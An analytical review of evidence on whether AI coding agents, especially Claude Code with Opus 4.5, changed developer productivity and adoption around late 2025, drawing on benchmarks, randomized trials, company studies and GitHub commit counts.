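Liu and Han compared the effects of the model and the harness with the effect of chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many runs unchanged. On the 45 hard problems, a typical rerun changed 13% of the outcomes. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which might have benefited from training in Claude Code, solved 36 or 37 problems there, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

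In one exception, a model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses on the larger set. OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit, and nearly all the runs that ended this way failed. But when Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with and without such a request, the success rates were 63% and 59%, a difference that chance could explain.

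Stronger models seem to depend less on the harness. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), Opus 4.6's scores in two harnesses differed by 0.9 points, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites another benchmark with the same pattern. But even a strong model can do much worse in an unsuitable harness, as GPT-5.4 did in CORE-Agent compared with Codex.

### Did Claude Code itself improve?

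The harness can explain the timing only if it changed at about the time people noticed the improvement. Anthropic revised Claude Code's Plan Mode on the day it released Opus 4.5, and added the link to the Chrome browser on 18 December. Developers probably made many smaller changes too, since they update these products often. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), for example, lists new versions of Claude Code on two consecutive days in April.

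Liu and Han tested the 1 September 2025 release of Claude Code, which predates both Opus 4.5 and the browser link, with a much later model, Claude Opus 5. It solved 34 of the 45 hard problems, compared with 35 or 36 for a release from a year later. The old release also cost less than half as much per problem, mainly because it did not turn on extended reasoning by default. The September harness was therefore good enough for a strong model to solve most of these problems. But Opus 5 may be less sensitive to the harness than Opus 4.5 was, and a test of 45 problems could miss a modest difference.

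*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, 2026) kept the model the same across 35 successive releases of one harness. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls without a matching gain in quality. Ben Sghaier also notes that programmers regularly blame the model when an agent gets worse after a harness update. They could also wrongly credit the model when a harness update makes an agent better, so Karpathy's view that the models were responsible is weak evidence by itself.

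In February 2026, Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* attributed the step change to Claude Code and Opus 4.5 together. Lambert had earlier wondered whether a small product change explained why the improvement seemed to come weeks after the model. These experiments don't rule that out because the agents worked without a user, and Plan Mode's questions, for example, can help only if someone answers them. To test Lambert's idea, researchers would have to give programmers Opus 4.5 in the November and late-December versions of Claude Code and compare their results.

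## Did developers get more work done?

By early 2026, coding agents were probably helping the developers who used them get more done. Researchers who studied companies found roughly 20 to 50% more pull requests, but a much smaller rise in finished software. It is harder to say how much the November and December models contributed, because nobody ran an experiment that gave them to some developers and kept others on older models.

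### METR's two trials

In early 2025, AI tools slowed down a group of experienced programmers. METR recruited 16 open-source developers and had them list 246 tasks they planned to do in their own code. It then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. Willison reported at the time that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

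METR collected these data between February and June 2025, so they don't cover later models. But the trial shows that people who know their work well can badly misjudge how AI affects it, with an average error of about 40 percentage points. Karpathy and Orosz may have been right about how their own work changed over the winter, but their impressions don't prove it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 code bases and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and AI reduced their time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals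 include zero, so AI might have made no difference to either group. The estimate for the returning developers is a speedup, whereas the first trial's was a slowdown, but the ten who agreed to come back may differ from the six who didn't.

METR thinks both figures understate the gain because the tasks that AI would have helped with most never entered the trial. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI wouldn't speed up and one 20-hour task that it would cut to two hours, AI would reduce the total from 38 hours to 20. But if the developer holds back the long task to avoid having to do it without AI, the trial will show no gain. One participant said they had avoided this kind of task.

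Other developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. One developer who joined completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some ran an agent in the background while they worked on something else, and had trouble saying how long either task took. METR (2026) considers the results a likely lower bound on the benefit to these developers, but "only very weak evidence" of how much that benefit had grown.

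The first trial had some of the same problems. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks that were hard to define in advance. So the trial's estimate of a 19% slowdown may also have been too pessimistic, although fewer developers depended on agents then.

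TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI reduced task time by 6% overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted saving at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. To estimate how much the missing tasks could matter, TFD then supposed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the data. This raised the saving to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large gain, but they can't account for tasks unlike any in the trial, such as one that AI shortens from 20 hours to two.

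METR published one estimate per group for the whole trial, so the estimates can't show whether AI helped more after November than before.

### Microsoft's rollout

Researchers can avoid the problem of refusals by observing people who choose their own tools, but they then have to estimate what those people would have done otherwise. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) did this for tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. In early 2026 the company offered its engineers two agents that run in a terminal, Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI. The researchers followed the engineers from 5 January to 29 April and counted the pull requests merged within 28 days.

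Their main estimate covers adopters, the engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January. For comparison, the researchers randomly split a sample of engineers who never used either tool into ten groups. Using data from the 461 days before the rollout, they found the combination of these groups' daily averages that best matched the adopters' output. After 5 January, the same combination served as a *synthetic control*, an estimate of how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the new tools. The adopters merged 24.0% more than this estimate, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

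This method removes the effect of anything that changed output for everyone, such as a holiday or a company-wide deadline, but not of anything that happened only to the adopters. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran a *placebo test*, pretending the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. This gave a change of -1.1%, with an interval from -10.6% to +8.6%, so the adopters had not already been pulling ahead in the autumn. They could still have differed in January, for instance if people about to start a busy project were keener to try a new tool.

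The 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent to the AI tools Microsoft's engineers already had. GitHub Copilot had been in their code editors for years, and by then it offered code completion, chat and an agent mode. The total gain over working without AI could therefore be larger. The 24% may also leave out part of the new models' effect. If better models made the editor's agent more useful, engineers in the control group would have benefited too, and the method would subtract their gain from the adopters' gain.

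The gain lasted for the four months of the study. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Hao He, Courtney Miller and colleagues had earlier studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Output in those projects, measured in commits (saved sets of changes) and lines of code, rose at first, but the gain faded in the second month and was gone by the third. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the newer tools may be better. They also point out that the Cursor study averaged over whole projects, so the average could fall as less enthusiastic users joined, even if the first users kept their gains, whereas their own estimate follows a fixed group of people.

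The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1% more when they used it on five or more. This doesn't show that using an agent every day raises output by half. An engineer who is on leave for most of a week will use the agent less and merge less, and engineers may use agents more in weeks when their tasks are easy.

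Copilot CLI came out ahead of Claude Code, with 24.9% more pull requests in weeks of use against 11.4%. Surveys at the time generally favoured Claude Code. Engineers may have used the two for different kinds of work, or Copilot CLI may have fitted Microsoft's systems better, since Microsoft owns GitHub. The result is not evidence against Anthropic's models, because Copilot can run them too. The researchers themselves used it mostly with Claude Opus when preparing the paper. (They are also employees of a company that sells Copilot, as they acknowledge.)

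### Who took up the tools

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found that the best predictor of whether an engineer would try Copilot CLI was whether their coworkers were using it. If more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high as if none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager used it. Coworkers may have copied one another or followed instructions, or similar people may just work together.

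Engineers who had used AI in their editor on more than 60 days in the previous three months had 83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who hadn't used AI in their editor at all. But once they had tried it, their odds of using it on at least five of the first 14 days were 12 to 15% lower, perhaps because they had a familiar tool to go back to. The engineers who had produced the most pull requests before the rollout were more likely to try Copilot CLI and to keep using it. Seniority and years at the company made little difference.

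This pattern could help explain why so many programmers noticed a change in the same few weeks. If people try a tool when their colleagues do, many will discover it at about the same time, including some who would have found it worth using months earlier. Microsoft's data begin in January, so they can't show whether this happened in December.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The announcement itself had little effect, but ten months later the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early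 2025.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, for users and non-users alike. It might have come from AI that affected everyone's work, such as automated code review, or from something else. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two methods that compare each adopter only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero.

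The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against developers having split changes into smaller ones to meet a target. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests. Developers also did not shift away from substantial work, since new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code bases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The difference agrees with Lambert's remark that the models were easier to use when building from scratch, and it may help explain why METR's first group, who worked on established projects, got slower.

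The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The load on each human reviewer doubled, and the company handed much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, although that is a crude measure of quality.

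### More code, but how much more software?

A merged pull request is one step towards something people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. The one-year gap reduced the risk that people in the comparison group were using the same tools undetected. The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that complete a line of code as the developer types and for agents that work alongside the developer.

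| Measure | Code completion, 2022 | Coding agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests created | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents led to more than eight times as many lines of code but only a fifth more releases, which are packaged versions of a program ready for users. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as review. From how much the increase shrinks at each step, they estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two would have to stay in fixed proportion. At 0.25, more code still adds little unless people also have more time to deal with it. Part of the difference may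 also come from agents writing longer code for the same purpose.

These percentages look much larger than Microsoft's, partly because they average each person's percentage change. Someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as a 200% gain. Commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. People also tend to adopt new tools when they are busy. When the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, commits rose by 23%, so busy periods may also explain some of the gain from agents.

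Companies also saw a larger increase in code than in finished work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms up to March 2026. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks they finished and put into service did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The length of the tasks, as predicted from their descriptions, didn't increase either. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the changes back for revision.

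Some of the extra output also creates later work. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merged pull requests as for those written by people in the same projects. Some effort also goes into work that pull request counts leave out. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers and found that after agents arrived in their projects, the developers tested somewhat more and wrote 77% longer descriptions of their changes, while their coding effort stayed about the same.

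Figures from AI companies need the same caution. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers there were getting more than twice as much done. His calculation assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. The result depends heavily on that assumption, since the GitHub developers' code also grew about eightfold while their releases grew by a fifth.

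### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was 2 times for March 2026, 1.3 times looking back to March 2025, and 2.5 times as a forecast for March 2027. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3 times.

Speed and value differ because people with AI take on different tasks. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The other 36 hours go on work that AI doesn't affect. The whole week's work would have taken 156 hours by hand, so AI has made the researcher 3.9 times as fast. But the website isn't worth three weeks of work, so nobody would have built it by hand, and AI has raised the value of the week's work by much less than the speed.

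*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) turns this into a general rule. The speedup on the tasks people did before AI is a lower limit on the gain in value, and the speedup on the tasks they do now is an upper limit. The reasoning is roughly that people with AI could still do their old tasks and spend the time saved on more of the same, so if they choose a different mix, they must prefer it. Without AI, the researcher in the example would need 3.9 weeks to produce this week's work, but would spend that time on something more valuable than a website.

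Saving a lot of time on a few tasks may also add little to total output. METR (2026) gives an example in which Claude cuts the time for some tasks by 80%. If those tasks make up 11% of all work, a standard economic approximation gives a rise in output of only about 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the 80% comes from the requests people brought to Claude, and Claude may save less time on other work of the same kind.

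This distinction affects how to interpret developers' accounts from that winter, such as Karpathy's remark about taking on projects he would once have skipped. Someone who takes on such projects can feel many times faster even though most of the extra output is work that wasn't worth doing before. Some of it may still be very valuable if AI makes possible a project that would have been impractical by hand.

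METR also has doubts about the survey answers. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of people invited by email replied, so the sample may overrepresent enthusiasts. And because the 2025 figure comes from memory, a year of excited talk about agents could have made the past seem worse.

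### Were the new models responsible?

None of these studies cleanly separates the effect of the November and December models from that of the gradual spread of agents. Demirer and colleagues come closest, by looking separately at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in February 2025. These developers already had an agent, so newcomers could not account for any change in the autumn. Their gain in commits fell after the initial enthusiasm, stayed fairly steady through the summer and early autumn, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. The gain stayed flat in a similar group who had adopted code completion in 2022, when the underlying model did not change.

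Growing skill with the tool might explain a slow rise, but it is unlikely to explain a sharp one in the weeks after a new release. The data stop on 22 December, so time off over Christmas can't explain it either. But they cover only four weeks with Opus 4.5, which arrived together with a lower price, looser usage limits and a revised Plan Mode. The rise was also measured in commits, which grew far more than finished software did. The rise is good evidence that something changed for existing users in late November, but weaker evidence that the model alone caused the change or that those users completed much more work.

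Demirer and colleagues also cite research by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi on Cursor, where users sent agents 44% more messages per week after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out. The increase was greatest for more complex tasks. Since Cursor has its own harness, changes to Claude Code could not have caused the increase. But the number of messages measures how much people used agents, which the lower price of Opus could also have raised.

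He and colleagues tested the Opus 4.5 release directly by checking whether developers who used AI gained more after the release than colleagues who did not use it that month. The difference was almost exactly zero. The test is weak because few people at the company were working without AI by then, and the records don't show which model anyone used. The comparison would also miss any benefit that the new model gave the non-users, for example through AI tools that the company's logs did not cover. As a check, the researchers repeated the test with an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and got an apparent gain of about 10%, though it was not statistically significant. They could easily have missed a real gain of that size from Opus 4.5. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI did rise fastest after Opus 4.5, but a larger share doesn't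 establish that the model increased the total amount of code.

A later event made it easier to isolate the model's effect. On 12 June 2026 a US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on the weaker Opus 4.8 in the same harness. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of them. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (interval -1.4 to +4.3). In the same paper, developers who switched to newer models between February and September 2026 got 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't switch (interval -4.9% to +10.2%).

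The merge rate was a poor test because it had almost no room to rise. Developers were already getting well over 90% of their pull requests merged, and in a sample Hua checked, 95% had been merged by the person who opened them. The weekly count is more informative, and it does not rule out a gain of up to about 10%. Neither measure would show whether people used the stronger model to attempt harder work.

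Hua's results show that a model can score well above its predecessor on programming tests without clearly increasing how much work the same users, with the same harness, merge over the following week. They can't establish what happened in November either, because the first model to make delegation worthwhile could change people's output more than later improvements do.

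## How did the spread of these tools compare with ChatGPT and later chatbots?

Visible use of coding agents rose steeply around the turn of the year, about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. ChatGPT spread faster and much further in its first two months, although its model was hardly more capable than those developers could already use. The first reasoning models were much better than their predecessors, but most ChatGPT users ignored them for nearly a year. How fast a tool spreads is therefore a poor guide to how much its model has improved.

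### Claude Code's share of public commits

The best public record of the rise comes from GitHub, where anyone can read the history of a public project. By default, Claude Code adds a line to the message of each commit it makes, naming Claude as co-author and giving an Anthropic email address. Researchers can search for this line and calculate what share of each week's public commits contain it.

AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that Claude Code accounted for about 0.7% of public commits (180,000 of 27.7 million) in the week of 29 September 2025 and 4.5% (2.6 million of 57.8 million) in the week of 16 March 2026.

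Most of the rise seems to have come in the middle of that period. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) put the share at 4% on 5 February. According to Amplifying, a research group that counts agents' public work, Anthropic described that figure as double the previous month's. The share therefore took about three months to rise from 0.7% to 2%, one month to reach 4%, and another six weeks to reach 4.5%. The estimates come from separate counts, so the exact pace is uncertain.

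GitHub dated the start of the rise slightly earlier, writing in a post about recent outages that agents' work had "accelerated sharply" since the second half of December. It began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale. Computing capacity is expensive, so this decision is stronger evidence of a real change than any programmer's impression. But the October plan suggests that GitHub was preparing for rapid growth before the November models came out.

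### What the count misses

A search for Claude's signature misses private projects, users who have turned the signature off, and users who commit Claude's code themselves. Some projects also combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which can delete the signature. Codex doesn't sign its commits, so commit counts are almost useless for estimating OpenAI's share.

Counts of signed commits probably miss a large part of agents' work. Between the two weeks that AI Focus compared, weekly public commits rose by 30 million, but commits with Claude's signature rose by only 2.4 million. Other agents' signatures added little, since all AI tools together accounted for about 5% of commits in March. Unsigned work by agents may explain much of the rest, but so may ordinary scripts that commit automatically.

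GitHub can also count work in private projects. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 110 million pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft. GitHub released the figure with its annual review, *Octoverse* (2026). Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) counted about 2.1 million pull requests with an agent's mark in one week of October, or roughly 9 million a month. The count based on public marks is therefore less than a tenth of GitHub's.

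The number of signed commits can also rise without agents doing more work. For example, a programmer who used to commit Claude's code by hand may start letting Claude commit it, and those commits then carry the signature. A signed commit may also consist mostly of code that a person wrote or corrected.

Some widely repeated figures for GitHub as a whole are even less reliable. Willison (2026) quotes Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, as saying in April that GitHub had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, which would be a 14-fold rise. But public projects alone had 27.7 million commits a week in September, a rate of 1.4 billion a year. AI Focus describes GitHub's 2025 total as 986 million *pushes*, uploads that can each contain several commits, so Daigle may have compared pushes with commits. Merged pull requests grew much less, from an average of 43.2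 million a month in 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), to 90 million a month in late April, a figure Brightmoor (2026) attributes to GitHub's chief technology officer.

### Adoption in established projects

Counting projects instead of commits prevents a few very active users from dominating the result. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 public GitHub projects for traces of 63 coding agents. Each project had at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and ten stars, which users give to projects they like. The traces included instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, co-author signatures, and the branch names some agents use. When the researchers checked about 400 flagged commits, they found only eight clear mistakes.

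By 21 February 2026, 12.1% of the projects had an agent's files or a setting that kept such files out of the public copy. Another 10.1% had no such files but did have commits or pull requests by agents, for a total of 22.2%. Robbes and colleagues also estimated how many projects they had missed. Only 61% of the projects with files also had visible commits by agents. If agents' commits are equally hard to detect in projects without files, the true total is 28.7%. They call this a very rough approximation because they could not observe the missing projects.

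A project counted as an adopter if it had even one instruction file or signed commit. In half of the projects with visible commits by agents, those commits made up less than 6.7% of all commits since adoption. Adoption was much more common in new projects. About 26% of the youngest tenth had agents' files, compared with 8% of the oldest tenth. Projects in C and C++ used agents for about the same share of their commits as projects in other languages, so the embedded engineer whom Orosz met may not have been typical even of people who work in C.

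The number of adopters grew faster after Claude Code's first release in February 2025 and faster again from mid-May, when several other agents came out. Growth slowed between September and December, then picked up sharply at the start of 2026. Robbes and colleagues had chosen their projects in August 2025, so this rise can't have come from people starting new projects over Christmas to try an agent. Companies such as Nvidia and MongoDB also began using agents in more of their public projects around then. Claude Code and Codex both spread faster in early 2026, so a cause that affected only Anthropic's customers can't explain the whole rise. GitHub Copilot's growth stayed fairly steady.

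### The forecast of 20% by the end of 2026

O'Laughlin and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue. In February they predicted that Claude Code would account for more than 20% of all daily commits by the end of 2026. This was less bold than it sounded, because the share would have passed 20% before August if it had kept growing as it did between September and March.

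The forecast has almost certainly failed. The latest counts of Claude Code's commits disagree widely, but none is high enough to meet it. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives 3.8 million signed commits for a week in late November, while its trends page had shown 11.5 million for a week in October. Commits are unlikely to have really fallen by two-thirds, because weekly pull requests with Claude's mark rose from 1.6 million to 1.9 million over the same period. The December report also shows Google's agent Jules dropping from 27,000 pull requests a week to nine, which looks more like a counting error than a collapse in use.

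Amplifying's running totals support the lower figure. Its *Coding Agents Index* (2026) had attributed 104.9 million commits and pull requests to Claude Code by 9 June, and the December report attributes 188.2 million commits to it by the end of November. The increase between the two totals averages about 3.3 million a week.

The number of public commits has probably grown a lot since March. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports 7.4 billion commits a month across GitHub, compared with about 1.2 billion at the rate Daigle gave in April. If public commits grew in proportion, Claude Code's visible share is now only 1 to 3%, lower than it was in March. Even if public commits had not grown at all, its share would be 6.6% on the lower count and 19.9% on the higher one, which is still just short of the forecast.

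Claude Code may well write more than 20% of new code if unsigned work is included, but the forecast's starting figure of 4% closely matches AI Focus's count of signed commits. The forecast would have been much closer if it had been about pull requests, since 17.5% of all new public pull requests carried Claude's mark on 30 November.

### Why did use rise a month after Opus 4.5?

The simplest explanation for the delay is the Christmas break, which Fowler thought had reinforced the change. The timing fits GitHub's date of late December. A holiday effect should also be easiest to see in public projects, because many people work on them in their free time. In mid-2026, Claude Code's public pull requests fell by only about 11% at weekends.

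A holiday can explain why people started using agents, but if free time had been the main cause, use should have fallen when they went back to work in January. Instead it kept growing, so many of those who tried an agent over Christmas must have found it worth keeping. A holiday can also raise Claude Code's share of commits even if its use doesn't grow, because other people commit less, but that effect would have disappeared by mid-January.

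Anthropic and OpenAI both raised usage limits over the holiday. According to Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025), the company doubled limits for individual Pro and Max subscribers from 25 to 31 December, in both Claude Code and the chat app. Geo News' *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday* reports that OpenAI doubled Codex's limits until 1 January. These offers could explain why both products gained users at once, but the offers and the holiday ended just as the fastest growth began.

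Anthropic's offer also excluded its Team and Enterprise plans. Amplifying reports that Anthropic said business subscriptions to Claude Code quadrupled after the start of 2026, while its weekly users doubled. The extra holiday usage can't have directly attracted those businesses, though some of their employees may have tried Claude Code on a personal account over Christmas and asked for it at work.

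The permanent cut in the price of Opus took effect with the model's release on 24 November, too early to explain the delay by itself. It could still have helped new users stay after the promotion ended.

The most popular posts about coding agents came too late to start the rise. Ryan Dahl, the creator of the programming tool Node.js, wrote on 19 January that "the era of humans writing code is over", and the post had 7.25 million views when O'Laughlin and colleagues reproduced it. Boris Cherny's post about how his team at Anthropic used Claude Code followed on 27 January. Posts like these may have prolonged the growth. Recommendations between colleagues probably did too, since Microsoft's engineers were more likely to try an agent when their coworkers used one. Less prominent posts in December could also have had some effect.

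Product changes are a weaker explanation. Claude Code's link to the Chrome browser came out at the right time, on 18 December, but it did nothing for Codex users. Anthropic launched Cowork, a version of Claude Code for general office work, on 12 January, when the rise was already under way. GPT-5.2 is a more plausible explanation for Codex's growth, because it came out on 11 December, only a week or two before GitHub's date.

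A combination of better models and free time fits this evidence best. The models made agents useful enough to keep using, and the holiday gave many people their first chance to try them. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published daily figures for business and individual accounts, which would help to separate the two effects. Businesses did not get the higher usage limits, and most did not have staff with time to experiment over Christmas.

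### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the reasoning models

Ability and adoption were only loosely connected in the earlier breakthroughs. The table uses METR's 50% time horizon, measured on its original tasks, as a rough common scale for ability, and compares each model with its developer's previous one. Adoption has no common scale because companies and researchers counted different things. An asterisk marks a figure that can't be compared with the others in its column.

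| Release | What was new | Time horizon: before and after | Early adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Interface and free access | About 36 seconds, little changed | About 100 million monthly users after two months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Model | 36 seconds to 5 minutes | No separate count of users* |
| o1, September to December 2024 | Model trained to reason | 9 to 39 minutes | 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day by August 2025* |
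| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Price, free access and downloadable model | Close to o1 on mathematics tests* | Top free iPhone app in the US within a week* |
| o3, April 2025 | Model and its use of tools | 39 minutes to 1.5 hours | Included in the figure for o1* |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, November 2025 | Model and price | 2 to 4.8 hours | 0.7% to 4.5% of public commits in under six months* |

ChatGPT mainly widened access to language models and added almost no new ability. OpenAI built it on GPT-3.5, a family of models that had finished training in early 2022, and developers could already use similar models through their own programs or a test page. ChatGPT added a free chat window and training for conversation, which made the model easier to use. It had a million users in five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

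GPT-4 was a much larger step in ability than Opus 4.5, although measurements of time horizons as short as GPT-4's are imprecise. Its time horizon was more than eight times that of GPT-3.5, which had finished training about a year earlier. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days, predicts less than a fourfold rise in a year, so GPT-4's time horizon was more than twice as long as expected. Compared with the same trend extended from GPT-5, Opus 4.5 was about 40% ahead on METR's original tasks and level on the newer ones. A matching rise in use is hard to find for GPT-4 because it was released inside ChatGPT, at first only to people who paid $20 a month.

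Few people used the reasoning models at first. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, but subscribers had to select it from a menu, wait longer for answers and keep within a weekly limit. GPT-5, released in August 2025, chose automatically when to reason. A few days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model on a given day had just risen from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from under 1% to 7%. Reasoning models had been available for eleven months by then, and o3 for almost four, but daily use among subscribers more than tripled once they no longer had to pick one from a menu.

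The table may also overstate the gain from GPT-4o to o1, because most of that gain is on tasks of up to 30 minutes, and Fithian found that longer tasks in this range are hardly more difficult for AI. But the Epoch Capabilities Index also shows a large improvement, with a rise of 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, compared with 3.7 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

DeepSeek-R1 spread quickly without advancing the state of the art. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of problems on a 2024 mathematics competition, while OpenAI's o1 solved 79.2%. But anyone could download R1 or use it free in an app that displayed its reasoning, and developers paid $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Many of its users had probably never tried a reasoning model, so the improvement over their previous chatbot would have felt like a sudden advance in AI as a whole. Programmers who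 moved from a chat window to Claude Code over Christmas were in a similar position.

### Was Claude Code a "ChatGPT moment"?

O'Laughlin and colleagues wrote that Claude Code's rise matched, and perhaps exceeded, the ChatGPT moment of early 2023. In their view, ChatGPT proved that people wanted to use AI, while Claude Code was a breakthrough in organising a model's output into finished work.

With both ChatGPT in 2022 and Claude Code in 2025, a technology that specialists had used for months suddenly attracted many more people. The models behind ChatGPT were ready, and OpenAI added a convenient way to use them. Claude Code already had its interface, tools and permission to act, and Anthropic added a better and cheaper model. The rise of Claude Code may well be due to a better model, while ChatGPT's success doesn't show that its model had improved.

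Claude Code reached far fewer people than ChatGPT. Anthropic has not published its number of users, but the potential audience was limited, since GitHub had a little over 180 million developers in 2025. Many developers had also already used coding agents. O'Laughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which 31% of respondents used them. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, most of its users had never talked to a capable language model.

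The comparison with ChatGPT looks better if it concerns how much work people handed over. A ChatGPT user in January 2023 might have asked for a poem and never returned. Programmers were paying up to $200 a month for Claude Code and letting it change their projects, and its annualized sales have since passed $2.5 billion, according to Amplifying. But O'Laughlin and colleagues overstated what this work amounted to when they wrote that one developer with Claude Code could do what had taken a team a month. Studies of companies found 20 to 50% more pull requests and a smaller gain in finished software.

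ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in a burst, whereas agents' output grew faster after the winter than during it. Claw Times (2026), citing The Information, reports that the number of pull requests agents opened on GitHub each month rose fourfold, from about 4 million in September 2025 to more than 17 million in March 2026. By September 2026 the number had risen another sixfold, to 110 million, and agents' share of all pull requests had gone from 17% to over 40%. Dating the breakthrough by use alone would place it in the spring or summer of 2026, several months after the programmers' testimony.

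## Did the change reach computer work other than programming?

AI also improved at other computer work, but not all at the same time. Models got much better at producing professional documents in late 2025, around when programmers noticed better coding agents. Agents had already made their biggest gains in operating a desktop by then. Agents still failed at almost every complete freelance project until mid-2026.

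### Is a coding agent a general agent?

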